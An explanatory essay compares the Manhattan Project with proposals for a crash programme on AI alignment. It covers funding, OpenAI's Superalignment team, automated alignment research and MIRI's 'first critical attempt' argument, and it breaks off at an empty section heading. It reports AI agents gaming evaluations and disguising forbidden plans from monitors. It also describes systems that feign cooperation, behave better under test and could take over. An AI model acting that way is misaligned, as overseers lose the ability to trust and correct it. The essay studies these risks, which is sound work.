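# Does the Manhattan Project Analogy Fit AI Alignment?

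## What the Manhattan Project was and what alignment means

The Manhattan Project was the secret programme through which the United States government built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what a chosen person or group intends, or what a chosen standard requires. Some people think alignment is a technical problem that a crash programme like the Manhattan Project could solve. A crash programme is a concentrated, generously funded effort to reach one technical goal quickly. Others think the comparison misdescribes the problem, the remedy, or both. The disagreement is partly about history, since the wartime project was messier than its reputation suggests, and partly about the word "alignment", which writers use to mean different things.

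### The wartime project

Just before Christmas 1938, the radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons struck them. This process, fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Physicists soon saw that an unchecked chain reaction would cause a huge explosion, but suitable material was hard to obtain. Uranium-238, the common isotope (isotopes are variants of an element that differ in their number of neutrons), could not sustain the reaction that a bomb needs. Uranium-235 might, but it makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. In 1941 the chemist Glenn Seaborg showed that plutonium, a new man-made element, was 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to fission, which opened another route to a bomb. A reactor could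 turn the plentiful uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists could then extract.

The US government moved slowly at first. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, puts the first government spending at $6,000, in February 1940. The physicist Enrico Fermi, who later led the team that built the first reactor, thought in 1939 that a bomb was unlikely. The outlook changed in July 1941, when a British committee codenamed MAUD estimated in a report that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. In late 1942 American theorists doubled their estimate of the material required, and in July 1943 they warned that a bomb would take three times more than they had thought. But from 1941 onwards the leaders of the effort had a specific physical argument that a bomb could work.

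After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Army took over construction. It set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942, General Leslie Groves took command in September, and President Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December. According to Gosling, no single decision created the project, and Roosevelt's approval followed from a series of smaller commitments that went back to 1939.

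Nobody knew which method of producing bomb material would succeed. In May 1942 the scientific committee in charge compared four methods: three ways of separating uranium-235 (gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge and electromagnetic separation) and a reactor that would make plutonium. The committee could not pick a front-runner, so it recommended all four. In November its military counterpart dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and moved the other three straight towards full-scale production. In 1944 Groves added liquid thermal diffusion, which an earlier committee had judged not worth pursuing. The project built its uranium plants in Tennessee and its production reactors at Hanford, in Washington State.

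Most of these plants failed at first. The electromagnetic plant's magnet coils shorted out. The gaseous diffusion plant went a long time without a usable barrier, the finely porous membrane on which the process depended. By the winter of 1944–45 the engineers were running the three uranium enrichment methods in tandem, feeding the weakly enriched output of one plant into another. At Hanford the first reactor shut down within two days of starting up because xenon, a fission product, was absorbing the neutrons. It was saved by the many extra fuel tubes that the contractor, the chemical firm DuPont, had built in as a margin, which some scientists had objected to as excessive caution.

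The best-known reversal was in the design of the bomb. At Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory in New Mexico, the designers began with the gun method, in which an artillery barrel fires one piece of fissionable material into another so that together they exceed the critical mass needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction. This worked for uranium. But plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously and releases neutrons. These would start the reaction too early, and the two pieces would melt before they met. On 17 July 1944 the laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun. Unless someone found another way to detonate plutonium, the material produced at Hanford could not be used in the war.

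The alternative was implosion, in which shockwaves from surrounding explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides until it becomes critical. A small group had been testing the idea at low priority. It had been taken more seriously since late 1943, when the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that much faster compression would make the implosion more symmetrical. Gosling notes that an implosion weapon still "looked like a long shot", but Oppenheimer now reorganised the laboratory around it, with one division to design the bomb and another for the explosive components.

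By early 1945, the makers of the uranium gun bomb were confident enough in it that they saw no need for a full test, but the implosion device needed one. Before that test, called Trinity, scientists considered the chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and dismissed it as extremely remote. The test took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and everyone present knew within seconds that the device had worked. That spring, the theorists had hoped for a yield of around 5,000 tons of TNT from the first weapon. The first detailed report from the site put the yield at 15,000 to 20,000 tons. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the official figure was 18.6 kilotons in 1945 and rose to 21 in 1963, which explains why official histories disagree. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later (2021)*, a radiochemical study of glass from the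 site, raises it to 24.8 kilotons, with an uncertainty of 2 kilotons.

The United States dropped the untested uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. Gosling puts the death toll at 140,000 in Hiroshima by the end of 1945 and 70,000 in Nagasaki by January 1946.

The Manhattan Project had a peak workforce of 130,000 and cost $2.2 billion, according to Fehner and Gosling's official account, *The Manhattan Project* (2012). A 2009 Congressional Research Service briefing, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, converts that sum to about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. At its peak, the project accounted for 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product. Its final cost was roughly fifteen times the original estimate of about $148 million.

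### The features that people borrow

People who call for a Manhattan Project on another subject usually have four features of this history in mind: one goal, a technical obstacle, concentrated resources, and a test that showed success. Each has a basis in fact, though the list simplifies what happened.

The Manhattan Project's goal was to build a working bomb in time to affect the war. The Congressional Research Service called this goal "clear and singular" in a briefing written when politicians were asking for a Manhattan Project for energy. The briefing tested that comparison and found that energy research had pursued at least three goals (diverse sources, commercial viability and environmental protection) that were not always compatible. It also found that private buyers would decide whether any new energy technology succeeded, whereas the Manhattan Project's only customer was the government,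 which had ordered the bomb and did not need to sell it. The briefing concluded that the project's history offered some guidance on funding and rather less on energy policy. Its questions about the goal and the customer apply to any new use of the analogy.

The obstacles were technical in that physicists, chemists and engineers could remove them without first settling a political argument. Secrecy helped by letting Groves make decisions with little regard to ordinary politics. But the political questions remained. In June 1945 a group of project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area before using it on Japan, and warned of an arms race. The committee advising on the bomb's use rejected the idea. In 1946 an American plan for international control of atomic energy failed when the Soviet Union refused it, and in 1949 the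 Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The engineers had finished their task by then, and their technical results could not have settled who should control the weapon.

The Manhattan Project concentrated money, scarce materials and a large share of the country's leading physicists to an unusual degree, and put one officer in charge of the whole effort. In early 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department nearly unlimited funds for a project they knew almost nothing about. But the project used these resources to pursue a wide range of methods. Groves told the reactor designers that time was worth more than money, and that they should pursue several approaches if none stood out. The project is therefore a precedent for trying several methods at once rather than putting all available effort behind the most promising idea.

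Trinity is the clearest of the four features, but it also has the most awkward exception. A full-scale test settled whether implosion worked. The Hiroshima bomb had no such test, because its designers judged that well-understood artillery, prototype trials and theory were enough. The project therefore offers two models of justified confidence, one based on a test of the whole device and the other on an argument built from evidence about its parts.

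Fear of a rival often accompanies these features. Scientists and officials hurried largely because they mistakenly believed that Germany might build the bomb first. According to Gosling, German scientists made little progress toward a weapon during the war, but the Allies did not learn this until 1944.

### What alignment means

An AI system is aligned when it pursues its alignment target, which may be a set of instructions, an intention, someone's preferences, or a body of values. Misalignment is a gap between the system's aims or behaviour and that target. The target has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise almost any disappointing result can count as misalignment after the fact.

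Suppose, for example, that a company installs an automated system to run its customer helpline and instructs it to make calls as short as possible. The managers want customers' problems solved quickly, but the system finds that the surest way to shorten calls is to disconnect anyone whose problem looks complicated, so it does. It has followed its instruction exactly, yet it is badly misaligned with what the managers intended. Whether the system counts as aligned depends on whether the target is the literal instruction or the managers' intent, so somebody has to specify the target.

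When a helpline's AI is misaligned, the damage is small and somebody will soon complain, but the debate about a Manhattan Project for alignment concerns much more capable systems. Superintelligence is the usual word for AI that far surpasses the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The debate is largely about what people should do before such a system exists. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The worry is that a misaligned superintelligence might pose this risk by pursuing the wrong target so effectively that nobody could stop or correct it.

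The terms are still worth keeping apart. The helpline is misaligned but threatens nobody's survival, while a system that does exactly what its owner wants could contribute to a catastrophe if the owner wants something terrible.

This last possibility depends on the difference between doing what an operator intends, often called intent alignment, and doing what is morally right, often called moral alignment. If a swindler asks an AI system to write letters persuading elderly people to hand over their savings, a system that writes them well does wrong even though it is aligned with its operator's intent. Refusing may be right, but it would break that alignment. No amount of engineering can make one system meet both standards in such a case, because they conflict.

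The two kinds of alignment also call for different work. Getting a system to follow an operator's intention looks like an engineering problem, because one can ask whether the system does what the operator intended. Deciding what the system ought to do when people disagree about right and wrong means taking a position in moral philosophy or politics, or finding a procedure that people with different values will accept. The wartime bomb did what its builders intended, but Franck's group asked whether anyone ought to drop it on a city, and Los Alamos could not have answered that question with a better design. Anyone assessing a proposal for a Manhattan Project for alignment therefore has to ask which kind of alignment it would deliver.

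### Building AI and aligning it

People often confuse two meanings of "a Manhattan Project for AI". One is a project to build advanced AI, usually before a rival does, as in American proposals for a government programme to acquire such systems. The other is a project to align AI, which would develop a method for making very capable systems pursue their target. The debate over whether alignment is a suitable problem for a crash programme concerns the second meaning.

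Building more capable AI and aligning it are easy to confuse because the same laboratories may do both with the same staff, and a system that follows instructions reliably is both a better product and a safer one. A single programme could have both aims, but they have different measures of success. A building project succeeds when its system can do more than earlier ones, whereas an alignment project could succeed without improving capabilities and could fail even while the systems improved every month.

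The Manhattan Project was a project to build something, so it is a more literal analogy for building AI than for aligning it. Some of its work was on keeping a dangerous technology under control, but this was a supporting activity. The Chicago laboratory set up a health division in 1942 to establish limits on radiation. Arthur Compton, who ran the reactor research, had the first experimental reactor built under a university grandstand in Chicago without telling Groves or the supervising committee. After they found out, Groves needed several days of review to be satisfied that the experiment posed little danger. Before Trinity, Army agents mapped everyone living within forty miles and planners prepared for an evacuation, but Fehner and Gosling record that the survey missed several ranch families, who received significant exposures. People took this work seriously, but they fitted it to the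 schedule for the bomb. A Manhattan Project for alignment would instead make control the purpose of the whole project.

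## The case for a single large effort to solve alignment

The proposals for such a project differ in detail, but they share an argument with four premises:

1. The main obstacle to aligning very capable AI is technical, so researchers and engineers can remove it.
2. What holds the research back is a shortage of skilled people, money and computing power.
3. Time is short, because superintelligence may arrive before research at its ordinary pace is ready for it.
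4. Whoever finds a solution can share it, so one success would serve every developer.

If all four are true, a government or a company should gather the best researchers, pay for whatever they need and set them a deadline. The claim that the obstacle is technical matters most, because two of the other premises depend on it. If the obstacle were instead a dispute about whose values an AI system should serve, extra staff and money would not settle it, and a laboratory could not pass on a settlement the way it can pass on a training method. The claim about time matters less, because a large research effort might still be worthwhile if superintelligence were fifty years away, although there would be no need to hurry.

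### Hammond's proposal

In his Politico essay *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond called alignment a "highly technical problem" without obvious policy solutions, and said some experts fear nobody will ever solve it. He thought the US government should fund research on the scale of the wartime project, which employed 129,000 people at its peak.

He argues that governments should fund alignment research because it is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. He was thinking particularly of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the circuits inside a neural network do. This research needs unrestricted access to large models, which few people outside the big AI companies have. Training such models costs millions of dollars, and companies are reluctant to spend that on a model they cannot sell. Government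 data centres could give thousands of researchers free computing power.

Hammond gave the project five functions. It would bring the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols. It would build secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks, and compel the companies to train and test risky models inside them. It would also give academic researchers access to large models and train models for the government's own use.

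A week later he filled in the details in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Under his plan, companies could freely continue low-risk work, including nearly all their existing products. To build models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, they would have to disclose their plans and accept outside audits. The riskiest training runs could happen only in government data centres.

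The follow-up also shows that Hammond wanted a project to build AI as well as one to align it. He wanted the government to pay for models far more powerful than companies could afford, including ones that people had reason to think dangerous, because this would reveal what such systems can do years before they reached the market. He acknowledged that this might produce a superintelligence by accident, but he preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions, where researchers might detect a hostile system as it acted. If alignment proved as hard as the pessimists believe, he argued, then either humanity is doomed anyway or the project would supply evidence for shutting the work down. His argument depends on containment, because if the data centre failed to hold such a system, the project would have caused the disaster it was meant to prevent.

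This also explains why he chose the analogy. The wartime project tried to master atomic weapons rather than delay them, and Hammond was arguing against people who wanted to pause AI development. He compared an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4 with $24 billion for the Manhattan Project in current dollars. The second figure is probably too low, since the Congressional Research Service had already estimated the project's cost at $22 billion in 2008 dollars, but a higher figure would only strengthen his point that governments can afford far more than alignment research receives.

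Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) called for a "San Francisco Project" to solve the technical problem of building safe AI. It described that problem as aligning AI "with social values", which is a broader goal than intent alignment.

### The crash project in "A+AI"

In *A+AI*, a survey of the threats from algorithms and AI, Don Byrd (2024) proposed a crash project whose most urgent goal was to make language models more reliable and easier to explain. Alignment, which he defined as making the goals of AI systems compatible with human wellbeing, was a longer-term goal that he thought would probably be harder. The project would also work on watermarking AI-generated material and detecting deepfakes. Byrd wanted it under international control, perhaps through the network of national AI safety institutes that governments were then setting up.

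He estimated that the project would need many thousands of researchers, perhaps tens of thousands, to have much impact. For comparison, he noted that the Manhattan Project employed some 40,500 people at its peak, excluding construction workers. This is a better benchmark than Hammond's 129,000, but it still overstates the scientific effort, because many of those people ran the production plants and did no research.

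Byrd also considered this question using the size of the AI field. He cited the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, who had called for companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics. Applied to staff, that would mean one safety researcher for every two people doing other AI research. Byrd first used an estimate of one for every thirty, which implied a fifteenfold increase. But his own reading of the available numbers, based on estimates from 2022, was about 500 safety researchers and 50,000 to 100,000 others. On those figures, the target would be 25,000 to 50,000 safety researchers, at least fifty times as many as there were. The estimates are rough and now old, but they suggest that "tens of thousands" was consistent with the one-third standard and not just a number borrowed from the war.

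Byrd saw an important difference from the wartime project in that nobody is clear about what would reduce the threats from AI, especially in the long run. He cited Kaushik and Korda, who argued in 2023 against a crash project on the ground that "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" about what AI safety means and how to achieve it. Byrd thought this objection had some truth but was not fatal. He thought the project should start with a fairly small team, including philosophers, to clarify what needs doing, and then grow quickly.

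The objection combines disagreement about how to achieve AI safety with disagreement about what AI safety means. The first disagreement is no great obstacle, since General Groves paid for several methods of making bomb material at once. An opinion piece in the Las Vegas Review-Journal later urged the Trump administration to pursue alignment the same way, with several ambitious lines of research inside one Manhattan Project-style initiative. The second disagreement is more serious, because researchers with different goals cannot tell which of their methods has worked.

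Byrd's reply addresses this second kind, and the bomb project gives it some support, since that project also began small and grew once physicists had good reason to think it could succeed. But Byrd assumes that a small team would come to agree on the goal. If its members kept disagreeing, adding people quickly would not give them a shared task.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, came closer than anyone else in 2023 to putting the idea into practice. Its *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a team that would try to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team.

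OpenAI's announcement contained all four premises. It called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited machine learning experts to join even if they had never worked on alignment. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The company believed superintelligence could arrive within the decade. It planned to share the results widely and considered work on the safety of other companies' models part of the job.

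OpenAI also defined its goal more precisely than Hammond did. It aimed to align AI with human intent, and said that managing the risks would also require new institutions for governance. It would consider the problem solved when the team's evidence and arguments convinced the machine learning and safety community.

The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Before relying on this system, the team would have to align it, which would take three kinds of work. AI systems would help people evaluate work too difficult for them to judge alone, an approach known as scalable oversight. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside the model. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that their methods caught them.

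The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, Leike resigned two days later, and the company dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, that the team had never received anything close to that share. His sources were about half a dozen people who knew the team's work and spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their stock in the company. They said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to new products.

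Nobody had defined the promise clearly either. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until a large share at the end.

This outcome is poor evidence about whether a crash programme could solve alignment, because OpenAI never ran one. A team of 25 worked for ten months of a planned 48, with far less computing power than its leaders expected. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

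Part of the explanation is specific to OpenAI. In November 2023 Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never came back to work, and Kahn's sources said that without him the team had no one with enough influence to win its arguments over computing power. Five of them thought the shortage worsened after the boardroom dispute. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning, so the dispute may not have been the main cause.

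Other parts of the explanation would apply to any company that sells AI, because its products need the same chips as its alignment research, and a team inside the company has to compete for them. Unlike Groves, the Superalignment team had to ask executives with other priorities for what it needed. Hammond's argument about public goods predicts this problem, and the episode strengthens his case for government money. It also suggests that a sponsor should state its commitment in a form outsiders can check.

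Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by describing an approach to safety that put more emphasis on rigorously testing the models under development and less on working out in advance how to make future models safe. They may have been defending a decision made for commercial reasons, but their position deserves to be taken seriously. If people learn to make AI safe mainly by studying each new model, a separate team with a four-year deadline is the wrong way to organise the work.

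### The scale of current efforts

The largest public fund to describe itself in these terms is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute leads. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £27 million and announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Those projects would average roughly £450,000 each if they received all the money, but the institute was planning a second round for the summer. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* gives £50,000 to £1 million as the typical range per project and converts the whole fund to $34 million.

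The Manhattan Project cost more than 600 times as much as the fund, even before adjusting for inflation since 2008. The AI industry is a closer comparison. The entire fund is about a sixth of Hammond's upper estimate of the cost of training GPT-4, a single model that OpenAI released in 2023.

Unlike Groves, the fund also spreads its money across economics, cryptography, cognitive science and other fields, and nobody directs the projects towards one design. OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, has come to favour this arrangement, a marked change from its confidence in a single focused effort in 2023. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, says that no one organisation working in isolation will solve the hardest problems, and that independent teams need to test different assumptions. But OpenAI also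 said that outsiders often find it difficult to do research that requires frontier models and a lot of computing power, which leaves the most expensive experiments with the companies.

Private donors now make individual grants as large as the British fund. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). *Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn, planned to give away $20 million to $40 million in 2026. However, that fund's grants also cover policy and other work.

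Staff numbers remain small. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 newsletter post, describes a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute that hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. It also describes Project Tailwind, which offers new organisations up to $20 million each from Coefficient Giving, and more in exceptional cases. A funder that advertises for founders on those terms is short of people and plans to support, so money may no longer be the main constraint in the United States. In China, by contrast, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* describes plenty of talented graduates who would like to work on AI safety, but almost no independent money to employ them.

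Much more American money may become available for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, Stan reports. That projection covers all causes, and it depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) reports that Anthropic has since done so, and asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. Many of the donors hold their wealth in AI, so a crash in the industry could also shrink the research budget. The Manhattan Project did not have this weakness because taxpayers funded it.

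### AI systems as the research staff

OpenAI still plans to build an automated alignment researcher, though the team that announced the plan no longer exists. If AI systems can do alignment research, a crash programme needs chips and good ways to tell whether the research has worked, but no longer has to find tens of thousands of experts.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken this furthest in public. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) presented an agent that reduced faults such as political bias in language models with very little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) addressed the harder problem of scalable oversight. Anthropic says its agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

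The most thorough study so far, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten known faults in other models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). Standard tests already existed for all ten.

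For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research, and five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A monitoring system, also Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code beforehand and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate program scored the results, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again.

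The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 would have closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks, which rewards improvement on all of them. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another would score 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under an ordinary average. A method that failed to improve one of the tests would score zero.

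The agents improved the scores for all ten faults, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. The best methods also raised scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and models trained with them nearly always did better than the untrained model in Petri, an automated audit that uses long conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

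To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and up to eight hours for the task. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic gives the example of deception, where the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human proposals closed 20 per cent. But the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals, and Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. They suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine. The agents cost about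 $4 an hour in computing fees, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers.

Another experiment bears more directly on the supposed shortage of talent. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human idea as a starting point and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so expert guidance made no visible difference for this kind of problem. But the agents mostly refined published methods, and on sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals used the same known technique. OpenAI argued in 2023 that aligning superintelligence would require scientific breakthroughs, and refining existing methods efficiently is not evidence that agents can make such breakthroughs.

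Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the original plan, in which one model aligns a more capable successor. They set Claude Sonnet 5 to work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of some 2,400 training examples that raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little data. But the two models were almost equal in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capabilities, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a model could align a much stronger one. The score also came from Petri, the same audit that the agent was trying to satisfy.

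The evidence that the ten fixes did no harm elsewhere is weaker than the headline suggests. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Yet scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed because the tests were too small to distinguish them from chance. Chen and colleagues say their check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

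The monitors confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these the agent ran the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. In others it imitated the format of the tests or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the winning methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system optimised more strongly for a high score might tamper with the evaluation.

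Their main reservation is that they studied only faults that existing tests can measure. They chose such faults partly for safety, since an objective score leaves less room for an agent to mislead a human judge. They say the results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some faults may take days of work to appear, which would make each experiment far slower than a 30-minute training run. Others may be so new or rare that nobody has written a test for them, which would leave the agents with no score to improve.

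Anthropic encountered a case like this soon afterwards. In September 2026, after examining cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it reported that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, so automated researchers could now work on reducing it, but people had to discover the problem first.

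## The case that alignment must work the first time

Anthropic could write the missing tests because the incidents that revealed the gap did limited damage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, argues that developers will eventually face a failure they cannot recover from. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its best-known writers, hold that the first AI system able to take over the world will differ from every system tested before it, and that nobody will be able to undo a mistake with it. If they are right, alignment has to work the first time it is tried on such a system.

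### The first critical attempt

The argument centres on the first critical attempt, the first time anyone runs a system able to take over in conditions where it could succeed. Before then, developers can survive alignment mistakes and correct them, but afterwards a misaligned system can stop them from doing so.

Developers may not be able to avoid the danger by watching how weaker systems behave and fixing whatever goes wrong, because a weak system can behave well for two reasons. It may have the right goals, or it may have goals that conflict with its developers' goals and cooperate only until it is strong enough to win by resisting. Further tests of weak systems will not distinguish these two kinds of system, because both will pass, and a model that recognises a test may behave better for that reason alone.

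MIRI also expects little warning. *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, that developers can enlarge an AI system by adding chips, and that a system able to improve itself could then improve even faster. If MIRI is right, there may be only a short period in which systems are strong enough for people to learn about superintelligence from them but too weak to be dangerous. Go is a favourable example, though, because a program can play millions of games cheaply and each has a clear winner, whereas most work in the outside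 world is slow, expensive and hard to score.

MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but it does not claim that alignment is impossible. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he considers none of the difficulties beyond human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. His example is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that most neural networks used for decades to compute each unit's output. The ReLU, a simpler function that turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, works much better, but the field took decades to discover and widely adopt it. Yudkowsky expects people to be relying on the alignment equivalent of sigmoids at the first critical attempt.

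This reasoning supports a halt as readily as a crash programme. It sets a very high standard, because the method must work the first time anyone tries it in earnest, and researchers can't rely on the usual trial and error to get there. Someone who thinks a large effort could meet that standard in time will want the effort. Yudkowsky thinks the research needs far longer than the time left, and anyone who agrees will want nobody to run such a system in the meantime. MIRI accordingly puts its hopes in an aggressive policy response. The two sides disagree about how long the research would take and how soon superintelligence will arrive, and the danger of the first critical attempt doesn't settle either question.

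The Manhattan Project had to answer one question correctly before the Trinity test, which was whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Its scientists could rely on established physics to dismiss the possibility, but nobody has a theory that predicts how a superintelligence would behave. If the implosion design had failed at Trinity, the project would have lost some plutonium and time, but its engineers could have tried again.

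### Three meanings of "binary"

People often call MIRI's view of alignment binary, but the word can refer to three separate claims:

- The outcome is binary: a catastrophe either happens or does not.
- Alignment is binary: a system is either aligned or misaligned, and being partly aligned is no help.
- Knowledge is binary: people have either established that a system is aligned or learned nothing useful about it.

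The claim about outcomes is plainly true of extinction, but less so of other existential risks, because a permanent loss of humanity's prospects can vary in size. It does not entail the other two claims. A dam either holds or bursts in a flood, but its wall can be slightly or much stronger than it needs to be, and an engineer can be 60 per cent or 99 per cent sure that it will hold.

A simple curve shows the same thing for AI. Suppose a number, a, measures how well aligned a system is, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely, and suppose the probability of catastrophe falls as a rises:

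P(catastrophe) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(a − 0.5)))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and k determines how sharply the risk falls around the halfway point. Nobody has measured a or k for any system, so the figures below are illustrative.

| Degree of alignment (a) | Risk if k = 50 | Risk if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 0.3 | over 99.9% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 99.3% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 0.7% | 38% |
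| 0.7 | under 0.1% | 27% |

On the steep curve, raising a from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the risk from 99.3 to 0.7 per cent, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 achieves almost nothing. Alignment comes in degrees here, but it behaves almost as if binary, because a rise of only 0.09 in a cuts the risk from 90 to 10 per cent. On the shallow curve, raising a from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the risk only from 62 to 38 per cent, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 also cuts the risk by about nine percentage points. The outcome is yes or no on both curves, but they differ in whether modest progress is worth anything.

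MIRI's side has reason to expect a steep curve, because a powerful system that pursues its target hard may sacrifice anything the target leaves out, so a small omission could do serious harm. The misaligned helpline did this on a small scale when it disconnected the difficult callers. On the other side, a mostly aligned system may still let people notice and correct its remaining faults, which would keep small errors small. Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives a value for k.

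Even if the curve is steep, researchers can be more or less certain about where a system lies on it. Suppose k is 50 and researchers know that a is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal odds. They should put the risk at 50 per cent. If new evidence makes them 90 per cent confident that a is 0.6, their estimate should fall to about 10.5 per cent, although the system itself has not changed.

The researchers may also be unsure where the danger begins. Suppose catastrophe is certain below some value of a and impossible above it, and this cliff edge is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Raising a from 0.4 to 0.6 then lowers the researchers' estimate of the risk from 67 to 33 per cent, close to the result on the shallow curve. If they don't know where the cliff is, they have to plan much as they would for a gradual slope.

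The all-or-nothing view therefore requires an irreversible outcome, a steep curve, and good reason to think that current methods leave AI far on the wrong side of that curve.

### The reply from iteration

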